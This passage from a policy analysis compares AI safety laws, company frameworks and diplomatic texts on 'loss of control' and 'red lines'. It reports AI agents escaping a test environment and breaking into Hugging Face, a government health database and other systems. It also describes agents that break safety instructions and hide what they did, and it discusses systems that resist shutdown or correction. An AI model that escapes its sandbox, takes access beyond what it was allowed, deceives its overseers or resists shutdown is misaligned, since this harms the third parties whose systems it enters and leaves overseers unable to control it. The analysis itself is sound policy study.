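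The word "approaches" leaves nearly everything to the company. The state sets no threshold, names no test, prescribes no safeguard and attaches no consequence to a bad test result. But a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue. Developers also may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or their compliance, and they must report serious incidents within fifteen days.

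The legislators wrote in the opening findings that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. California therefore required all the large companies to do what the more careful ones were already doing.

Because the act uses computing power to define which models it covers, a developer's framework need not cover a model that reaches a dangerous capability with fewer than 10^26 operations. The state's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change the definitions. Military work may also be exempt, because the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

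SB 53 uses the word "meaningful", which negotiators in Geneva gave up. The act's catastrophic risks include cyberattacks and serious crimes that a model carries out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", but it creates no duty to maintain such oversight.

### New York: a ban that lasted six months

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with stricter core requirements than California's law. The bill prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). The bill's text on the New York State Senate website also required developers to write a safety and security protocol that described their testing in detail.

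Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December but got the legislature to agree to rewrite it. In a memorandum, she objected that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026)). Andrews, writing for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, attributed the changes to pressure from the technology industry, which conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reported that text from California's law replaced much of the original.

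Hochul's objection had some merit, because a developer could not know before release whether a court would later call a risk unreasonable. The negotiators solved this by removing the ban, but they could have defined its terms instead, as the negotiators on cluster munitions did with "unacceptable harm".

She signed the final act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle the same ten subjects as in California. They have 72 hours to report a serious incident, and fines rise from $1 million for a first violation to $3 million for later ones. The largest difference is a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services. Developers pay for the office, which can issue rules, including further reporting requirements (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley Rein).

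The table compares the main elements of the 2023 design with what each later text kept.

| Text | Thresholds | Tests | Protections | Pause | Outside check | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals' design, 2023 | Developer names dangerous capabilities | Regular, to catch early signs | Set in advance for each capability | Yes, in training and release | Outsiders can verify and criticise | None |
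| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Company sets them, with outside advice | Company assesses whether a model has crossed them | Company explains them | Yes, "in the extreme" | Company explains "how, if at all" | None |
| EU code, 2025 | Company sets them and gives reasons | Required | Required until the risk is acceptable | Yes, if the company judges the risk unacceptable | Independent evaluators, with exceptions | Fines under the AI Act |
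| SB 53, 2025 | Company describes its own | Company describes its own | Company describes its own | Only if the company's framework contains one | Company describes its use of third parties | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, final text, 2026 | The same, "in detail" | The same, "in detail" | The same, "in detail" | Only if the company's framework contains one | The same, plus a state office with power to make rules | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

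The laws in the two American states added penalties but dropped the pause. In 2023, however, ARC Evals had written that outsiders would probably want higher standards than companies had imposed on themselves, and it hoped the companies' experience would help regulators set them. Legislators in both states did try to go further, but their governors blocked both attempts.

### What Anthropic promises now

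Anthropic organised its original policy around AI Safety Levels, each of which paired a level of capability with the protections it required. The company committed to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up (PC Gamer). Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

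The new version relies on disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) includes recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, rules for external review of those reports, and an appendix of commitments relating to competitors. *Time* magazine reported that the company still promised to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. This condition is much narrower than the old one, since it would not apply if the leaders thought a competitor was ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective from 8 July, keeps the same structure.

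ARC Evals had designed an exception for this situation, under which a company admits that its scaling is no longer safe and continues scaling. Anthropic rewrote its commitment instead of using the exception. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and some have concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything.

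Other companies had already made their promises depend on what rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, so that it could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

California's SB 53 had been in force for nearly two months when Anthropic dropped the pause, but the law did not prevent this. Anthropic had published a separate document to comply with SB 53, and Anthropic (2026) still described its responsible scaling policy as a "voluntary framework". Even if the pause had been in the document the state can enforce, the company could have removed it by publishing the new version with a justification within thirty days. The signatories' promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they cannot manage is an obstacle in principle, but they may also change their approach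 to that promise if they explain the change publicly.

The law and the companies' practices had come to depend on each other. California's legislators took the standard from the companies, and Anthropic then lowered its own standard, citing weak regulation as one reason.

### Something to enforce, or permission to set one's own standard?

Supporters of published frameworks can argue that other rules would be hard to enforce, because a state attorney general has no settled science of AI testing to rely on. If a company promises in writing to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and then releases one untested, the attorney general only has to compare the promise with the conduct. A company also breaks the law if it lies about its testing. SB 53 protects employees who report violations, and they are the people most likely to know of them. Once every large developer has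 to publish its framework, outsiders can see whose is weakest.

Legislators can also build stricter laws on a statute of this kind. In May 2026 the New York senator Andrew Gounardes introduced *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which would set minimum standards for the frameworks. A companion bill on the Senate's website covers independent verifiers, who would check whether a developer complies with its framework. Both proposals would make little sense if companies did not already have to write frameworks.

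The opposing argument is that the companies decide what counts as safe. "Right now, the companies write their own rules", Representative Sara Jacobs said when she presented a federal bill in November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Enforcement does little to correct this, because the state can only hold a company to the rules that company wrote.

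Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until outside testers have tried and failed to defeat its safeguards. Another promises only to "consider the results of testing" when it decides on release. If both then release equally dangerous models without outside tests, the first has broken the law but the second probably has not. Legal departments that notice this will advise vaguer promises, and the law will penalise the companies that were most specific. Words such as "appropriate" give governments this kind of discretion in weapons texts, while AI companies get it by writing their entire safety policies themselves.

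The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for the largest companies.

Unlike voluntary policies, the laws make it riskier for companies to mislead the public about their safety work. But they do not set a required level of safety, and the February rewrite shows that a company under competitive pressure may lower its own standard. The EU's code comes closer to doing both because the Commission can challenge a company's framework as inadequate, but the Commission has had its enforcement powers for only a few months.

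### What Congress might put back

Three federal proposals would restore some of what the state laws left out. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to run an evaluation regime and would allow the government to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, and none had passed by early December 2026.

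The FRONTIER Act began as a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports (Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). That version counted any theft of a model's weights as a serious incident (bill text, U.S. House of Representatives website), whereas the state laws count a theft only if somebody dies or is injured. Trahan's revised bill, which Obernolte has not formally joined, contains no binding federal safety standards. It would bring back the outside check and let the government stop a release, but would leave most standard-setting to others.

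Private verifiers would do the checking. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argued that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of verifiers would serve the government better (Capitol Releases). As in other industries, developers may look for the most lenient verifier unless the government also oversees the verifiers.

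Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on independent verification organisations, but it would require government approval before a company can release an advanced model. ARC Evals wanted development to continue until a test showed danger, whereas Schiff's bill would block release until someone has shown that the model is safe enough. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill's approach as a formal version of the Trump administration's current one.

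The SAFE AI Act, from Jacobs, the Republican Celeste Maloy and the Democrat Don Beyer, would restore the most and is the only one of the three with formal support from both parties. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Developers would be liable for unintended harm their models do to third parties, and violations would bring civil penalties. The bill therefore has a counterpart for every column of the table, but the government would make decisions that the 2023 design left to the developer.

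The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that deals directly with scaling. The state laws are mostly about releasing a model or using it widely inside the company, but the pause of 2023 applied to training more powerful models. Under the Act, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require developers to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". It could also require specified levels of "meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. An official would then have to decide what "meaningful" requires of a particular laboratory, a decision the governments in Geneva have avoided for thirteen years.

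Most of the act's measures would not apply for eighteen months, although the power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately. If Congress passed the act in January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028. External safety audits may return sooner, because the SI Force, the White House's AI task force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors. However, an administration can withdraw such a demand much more easily than Congress can repeal a statute.

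## What happened to "loss of control" and "red lines" in AI diplomacy?

Campaigners in Geneva asked governments to require human control, while AI safety researchers warn governments about "loss of control", a term they don't all use in the same way.

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it". Such a machine acts too fast for people to step in, even though it doesn't resist them, so they need to be sure beforehand that they have given it the right purpose. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off or rewriting it, because either would keep it from reaching the goal. Researchers now call a system that accepts correction "corrigible", and much of the technical work on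 loss of control is about how to build one. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, described how people could lose control even if no system resists correction, because companies and governments hand over so many decisions to AI that people can no longer take them back.

In all three cases, people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, but the cases call for different rules. If models may hide what they are doing, somebody has to test them for deception and change how developers train them. If the more likely problem is an overloaded supervisor, as it was with the Patriot crews in 2003, the remedies are operator training, staffing and liability.

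### What the official texts cover

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at the first AI safety summit, in England. The signatories wrote that substantial risks might come from misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the researchers' word for getting a system to pursue what its makers or users want, so the governments had accepted the technical account of the problem, although in very mild language and without attaching any duty to it. The EU then repeated the phrase almost word for word in a recital, an explanatory paragraph, of its 2024 AI Act.

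The summit also commissioned a scientific review under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner. Its first full edition, the International AI Safety Report of January 2025, separated "active" loss of control, in which a system works against human oversight, from "passive" loss of control, in which people stop overseeing a system because they trust it too much or cannot understand its decisions. The second edition, from February 2026, describes scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, so a system that escaped its developer for a week and was then shut down would not count. It concluded that current systems could not yet cause such a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant abilities.

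The EU's code of practice has a lower threshold. It defines the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and makes it one of four risks that every company signing the safety chapter must assess. The other three are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The definition covers any cause, but the code's list of likely sources leaves out overworked staff and is nearly all about the model: deception, resistance to changes in its goals, seeking power, and copying or improving itself.

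California's SB 53 uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it. Under its rules on reporting incidents, a loss of control is reportable if it causes death or bodily injury. The act also lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a catastrophic risk, but only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Its clause on cyberattacks and serious crimes without meaningful human oversight also covers cases where people simply failed to supervise the model, because it does not require the model to have resisted anyone.

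China's official texts come closest to describing an AI that resists human control. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says developers should ensure that AI always remains under human control. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an AI safety governance framework, whose list of future risks includes AI acquiring resources by itself, copying itself, seeking power and trying to take control from people. Few Western governments had stated the idea so bluntly in an official document. A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles. The framework is guidance, so Chinese companies are not legally required to follow it.

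| Text | A model that resists correction | People who fail to supervise | Consequence for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Implied by "alignment" | Not mentioned | None |
| Chinese governance framework, 2024 | Yes, including seizing control | Secondary | None by itself |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 and 2026 | Yes ("active") | Yes ("passive") | None |
| EU code, 2025 | Yes, the main concern | Only if people can no longer stop the model | Fines under the AI Act |
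| SB 53, 2025 | Yes, if the harm could be catastrophic | Yes, for cyberattacks and serious crimes | A duty to plan and report, with penalties |
| UN scientific panel, 2026 | Yes | Yes, through poor security | None |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Yes, through "misalignment" | Not mentioned | None |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Officials got a case to apply these definitions to in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI's agents had also been involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a software library. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached third-party systems during similar tests.

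The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of forty experts that the General Assembly set up in 2025, devoted its first brief to the July incident. The brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), uses "loss of control" for any case where people are unable to "reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. Bengio co-chairs this panel too. The word "reliably" sets a lower threshold than his Safety Report did in February, since people may stop a system once without being able to count on doing it again.

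The panel's "default interpretation" of what had gone wrong was that somebody had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they did. Bengio said researchers had long named three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned against taking comfort in that uncertainty.

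Whether the July episode counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. It does not meet the Safety Report's, because people regained control, but it arguably meets the EU's and the UN panel's, at least for five days. It would not be reportable as a "loss of control" under SB 53, which uses the phrase only for cases involving a death or an injury. SB 53 also covers models that deceive their developer to get round monitoring, even if nobody is injured, but only if the episode shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI could have disputed whether the episode met either condition.

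### Five red lines from Beijing

A red line is a use or behaviour of AI that governments forbid regardless of its benefits. The best-known early list for advanced AI came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed on five red lines. No AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, increase its own power unduly, substantially help people to build weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks by itself, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability to do any of this. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University, signed the statement.

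Most of these lines restrict a system's capabilities, which makes them stricter than a ban on conduct. A developer whose model could run a damaging cyberattack would cross the line even if the model never ran one.

Two months later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU met in Seoul and recognised severe risks from models that might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or by replicating "without explicit human approval". The wording is close to Beijing's, although researchers had used similar phrases before both meetings. The ministers discussed the behaviour as a risk for governments and companies to assess, and did not adopt the prohibition. The companies' commitments at the same summit let a developer continue if it judged its safeguards good enough, whereas a red line would stop it regardless.

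### The Global Call

On 22 September 2025, as the UN General Assembly opened its 80th session, more than 200 prominent people and over fifty organisations signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which asks governments to agree on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the campaign. More than 300 people and over ninety organisations have now signed. They include eleven former heads of state and ministers, the former head of the chemical weapons watchdog, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer signed as individuals, while the Chinese developer Z.ai signed as a company.

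The organisers define red lines as specific prohibitions on uses or behaviours "deemed too dangerous to permit under any circumstances", and they asked for lines that are operational and robustly enforced. They do not endorse particular lines, leaving that choice to scientists and diplomats, which made the call easy to sign. The campaign's website does give examples. Those on uses of AI include launching nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, impersonating humans and killing people with weapons that lack "meaningful human control". That phrase is Article 36's, again used without its reference to individual attacks. The examples on AI behaviour include self-replication and a "termination principle", under which nobody may develop a system that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control of it.

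Governments have gone furthest in restricting uses of AI. The EU's AI Act bans several, including social scoring, and UNESCO's members have adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance. A court can judge whether an official or a company has broken a ban of this kind. A ban on self-replication is harder to write, because somebody has to test what a model can do and decide how much copying or self-improvement counts, all before the model is finished. The campaign's example would allow a system to replicate with "explicit human authorization", so it does not quite meet the campaign's definition of a red line. It is closer to a licensing rule, which may be more workable.

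The organisers suggested that states might endorse initial lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, discuss them at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July, and by the end of the year either start a General Assembly resolution or announce treaty negotiations. The campaign reports contact with diplomats from more than twenty countries and six workshops in six months, at which the same six subjects kept coming up: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. It reports no government endorsement of a specific line. By early December 2026 there was no international agreement of the kind it had asked for.

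### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of leaders and AI executives. The Élysée published the resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) that evening. It lists "loss of control", along with cyber and weapons misuse, among the risks that governments and developers will try to reduce through a common framework for evaluating models. It does not mention red lines or thresholds.

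According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers will support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that allows no outside testing today could say that its existing arrangements provide for none. In a separate paragraph, all the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards and to independent evaluation, without either qualifier. However, the standards are those that national authorities establish or recognise, and most countries have hardly any for frontier models.

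Developers also promise fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations "within their control", during training and internal use as well as after release. The phrase is probably there to protect companies that publish their models' weights, since they cannot switch off copies that other people run. Read literally, though, the promise does not cover "loss of control". Agents working from someone else's servers, as OpenAI's did in July, may already be outside their developer's control.

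The call's signatories saw value in sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents", a point missing from earlier texts. This wording treats loss of control as something that has already happened and may happen again. The signatories also committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems in general, but the text sets no duty to report these incidents and leaves open whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

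Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries and ten companies as signatories on the first day. The Dutch government's list has nine of each, including Britain and Japan. Two weeks later Macron spoke of eighteen heads of state and government and eleven AI leaders. Google, Meta, the United States and China had not signed when Stanciuc wrote, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. CeSIA, which had helped launch the red lines campaign, complained that the declaration lacked teeth. The declaration sets no shared limit on risk, so nobody can show that a signatory has exceeded one.

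### The Secretary-General's year

On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres closed a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, by calling for a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He urged member states to develop it within a year and to put independent oversight in place (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The framework would contain shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot manage this alone (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

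This is a framework for managing risk, and it contains no prohibitions. Guterres did use red-line language about weapons, calling the idea of a machine choosing whom to kill "absolutely unacceptable". The next day, he told the Security Council that humans must always keep control over life-and-death decisions and repeated his call for a treaty on autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). On frontier models, he asked for "common baselines". His deadline falls almost a year after the Global Call's, and he leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to meet it.

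Two leaders at Bridgetown suggested how rules might bind a company that no small state can regulate. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted the buyer's right to cut off a model in an emergency to be "a condition of the sale". Macron argued in a video message that access to markets should depend on accepting the Paris principles. Both ideas would have the buying side set the conditions, unlike Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, in which the seller had set them.

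### Did the incidents change the wording?

On "loss of control", the 2026 texts do differ from earlier ones. The governments at Bletchley wrote of risks that "may arise", and the ministers in Seoul wrote of capabilities that models might have. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which leaders from twenty countries and the European Commission issued on 21 September 2026, cites events that had already happened. The leaders wrote that they had recently seen AI systems get round the safeguards on tests, exploit weaknesses and gain "unauthorized access to real-world systems" (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They concluded that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control".

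Two days later the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Bengio told the ambassadors that companies' agents had violated their instructions, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for keeping advanced AI under meaningful human control, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Amodei of Anthropic said loss of control could follow if capabilities grew faster than developers' ability to manage them, which is Wiener's worry about speed on a scale of years. The same day, Australia's prime minister, who had signed the September call, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

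The incidents only partly explain the change. France, which convened the Council meeting and hosted the Paris Call, had already made AI safety a priority of its G7 presidency in February, months before the break-in. Governments were also talking about AI far more. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 statements in the General Assembly's debate mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Few of those statements were probably about escaping agents. But the September call gives the incidents as its reason, which the signatories would have struggled to do a year earlier.

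The term "red lines" gained much less acceptance. Neither the September call nor the Paris Call includes it. The September signatories came closest when they asked UN members to explore an international institution able to "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", which would provide for a meeting but not a ban. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", which rules out even such an institution. Washington did conclude a narrow deal with China on AI incidents in the same period. The two governments apparently find it easier to share news of accidents than to agree on what to forbid.

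Domestic proposals in the United States go further. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies sort models into hazard levels, as the Department of Energy does with nuclear facilities, and set safeguards for each level. Loss of control would be one of the hazards. Officials would have to test the levels against real incidents, so they would have to decide whether an episode like July's counts as loss of control.

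### Whose terms are they?

Some critics think officials have adopted the wrong vocabulary. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the UN panel treated the Hugging Face break-in mainly as a failure of model alignment. They argue that a company failed to supervise its own test, and that talk of "loss of control" makes this failure a technical mystery while "sidelining tried-and-tested corporate liability". The wording gives them some support, because "loss of control" describes an event without mentioning who lost control, whereas the last of Article 36's three requirements was that people answer for the outcome.

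The panel had named poor security as the default explanation, so the critics' disagreement with it is partly about emphasis. The legal texts also weaken the complaint that "loss of control" hides responsibility. SB 53 and the EU code require a named developer to plan for loss of control, and in California the developer must also report some cases or pay a penalty. The term seems to hide responsibility only when the text that uses it gives nobody a duty. The complaint is much stronger against the Paris Call, which nobody can enforce.

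Another objection is that warnings about future machines distract from the harm AI already does through surveillance, discrimination or abuse. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this claim on about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, in three experiments published in 2025. Participants who read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat worried more about catastrophe but no less about immediate harms, which already concerned them more. The experiments measured readers' opinions, though, and a ministry with only a few officials working on AI may be less able to deal with both kinds of harm at once. The texts themselves give mixed evidence. The red lines campaign includes mass surveillance, impersonation and children's safety among its examples, but the Paris Call's list of priority risks includes none of these.

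The suspicion that the terms serve large developers is harder to dismiss, since the developers use them so readily. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported on 2 December, in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all asked for strict limits on the same day. Amodei proposed audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to help build the next one. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that suit the firms they are supposed to restrain (AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026)). Large companies can afford auditors more easily than small ones.

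At the Security Council, Bengio addressed a related suspicion, that the warnings are a marketing stunt. He said the agents' behaviour was well documented and independent experts had confirmed it. He also rejected the companies' claim that competition leaves them no choice: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." A pause before each new generation of models would also fall hardest on the few firms that build them, which makes it an unlikely strategy for regulatory capture.

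The record of November fits a different version of the suspicion better than Sacks's. About three weeks before that report, Anthropic and OpenAI had signed a declaration that let them decide when outside testing was appropriate. They may sincerely want rules that also bind their competitors but be unwilling to bind themselves first, a position ARC Evals anticipated in 2023 when it designed an exception for developers who feared their rivals. But a company in that position gains from a term like "loss of control" as long as governments repeat it without attaching a duty, because the company can show concern without accepting any obligation.

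## What should AI safety researchers do if they want to shape policy language?

A government can use the term "loss of control" for years without requiring anyone to prevent it. Researchers who want the requirement as well as the term could introduce a loose term early and let a coalition define it, publish a definition and a test before campaigning starts, or leave the vocabulary to others and push for thresholds, powers and penalties. Each strategy has worked in some cases and failed in others.

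### Starting with a loose term

Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on networks of experts, observed that decision-makers often need a crisis or shock before they break institutional habit and consult specialists. A group whose phrase is already in use has an advantage at that moment, and a loose phrase attracts allies who would disagree over a precise one. "Meaningful human control" went from a British pamphlet to the record of an intergovernmental meeting in thirteen months. The cluster munitions campaign did better, because its allies replaced "unacceptable harm" with technical criteria fifteen months after governments first endorsed the phrase.

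"Frontier AI" is a more recent case. By October 2023 Britain had organised an international summit around the term. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* defined it as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". According to Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), Jack Stilgoe, who took part in the summit, said OpenAI had coined the term and complained that ministers had let the industry set the agenda.

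The weakness of this strategy is that a friendly coalition can't stop others from defining the term. Ahead of the same summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed good practices but let companies decide which ones to follow, describing them as "best placed to determine their applicability". In Geneva, governments that opposed a treaty helped write the definition, under a rule that let each of them block it.

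### Starting with a definition and a test

Anyone who applies a rule needs to know what counts as breaking it, and AI safety researchers are unusually well placed to tell them. *Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) attributes the AI safety community's policy successes, such as the national AI safety institutes and the series of summits, partly to structured evaluations that produce numbers, which policymakers tend to regard as rigorous. This explanation is plausible, but the example is weak because the evaluations it cites came from Britain's AI Safety Institute, so they cannot explain why Britain founded the institute.

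Legislators can copy a number from a revoked order into a new bill without losing any of its meaning, which they can't do with an adjective. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used a threshold of 10^26 computing operations to identify the most powerful models. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but CSIS found that most state bills on frontier AI still take their threshold from it.

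Governments can reject a precise definition if it demands too much. The robot arms control committee's 2014 standard of "full contextual and situational awareness" was clearer than Article 36's, but governments ignored it. Legislators can also drop parts of a clearly designed policy. ARC Evals' responsible scaling policy spelled out tests, protections and a pause, but American legislators adopted the document without the pause.

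### Starting with powers and penalties

A regulator with the power to order a company to stop can act without an agreed theory of what went wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), commenting on a blueprint for governing frontier AI, pointed out that a testing requirement is binding only to the extent that the government's testing body has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. It also argued that liability for severe harm would give the other obligations consequences. On this view, researchers should spend their time on budgets and liability clauses.

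Policy vocabulary also changes quickly with political fashion. The 2023 "AI Safety Summit" became the "AI Action Summit" by early 2025, where US Vice President JD Vance said, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety", according to Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*. Britain and the United States both removed "safety" from the names of their testing institutes. The state bills kept the substance throughout, according to CSIS.

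In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI helped the MP Alex Sobel draft an amendment to a cybersecurity bill in March 2026. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. It defines an emergency by its effects, such as large-scale disruption of critical infrastructure, so the minister would not first have to decide whether a model was "superintelligent" or "misaligned". As of May, the Commons had not yet considered the amendment.

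This strategy has the worst record in legislatures. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and none of the newer state bills that CSIS compared has such a provision. After the veto, state legislators moved from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In July 2025, California legislators amended SB 53 to require developers to hire outside evaluators, but they dropped the requirement from the final text that September. New York's legislators dropped a similar requirement. Illinois kept it in SB 315, so the demand is not hopeless. Still, CSIS concludes that the strictest bills failed while those that matched industry practice became law.

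A bill that creates federal powers may also weaken state laws. The Great American AI Act was the discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act. In July, *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful on balance as written because it would override state AI laws so broadly.

Powers also need defined words eventually, as the army's easy compliance with the 1987 American law on missile defences showed.

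### One duty in three wordings

The differences are easier to see in an example clause. Suppose a legislature wants developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, and its drafters have three versions of the clause. The figures in the last one are invented.

- A developer shall test its frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
- A developer shall, where appropriate, test its frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
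- At least 45 days before releasing a frontier model, a developer shall give the national testing body access to it with its safeguards switched off. Within 30 days the body shall measure whether novices using the model can plan the production of a biological weapon at more than twice the success rate of novices using a search engine. If they can, or if the body has not reported, the developer shall not release the model until the body certifies that its safeguards prevent such help. A developer that breaks this rule shall pay 3 per cent of its annual worldwide revenue, and the body may order it to withdraw the model.

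| What the developer does | Bare duty | "Where appropriate" | Named tester, threshold, deadline and consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs no test and releases the model | Breach | Complies if it can defend the decision | Breach |
| Has its own staff set an easy quiz | Probably complies | Complies | Breach if it relies on the quiz |
| Tests with the safeguards on, so that the model refuses to answer | Probably complies | Complies | Breach if it relies on that test |
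| Tests a month after release | Complies | Complies | Breach |
| Finds a dangerous capability and releases the model anyway | Complies | Complies | Breach, unless the body certifies the safeguards |
| Never tests whether the model can carry out cyberattacks | Arguably a breach | Complies if it can defend the decision | Complies |

A bare duty to test looks strict but lets the developer choose the test, the date and what to do about the result. A court might read "test" to mean a competent test, but a prosecutor would first have to prove what competence required when the science was unsettled.

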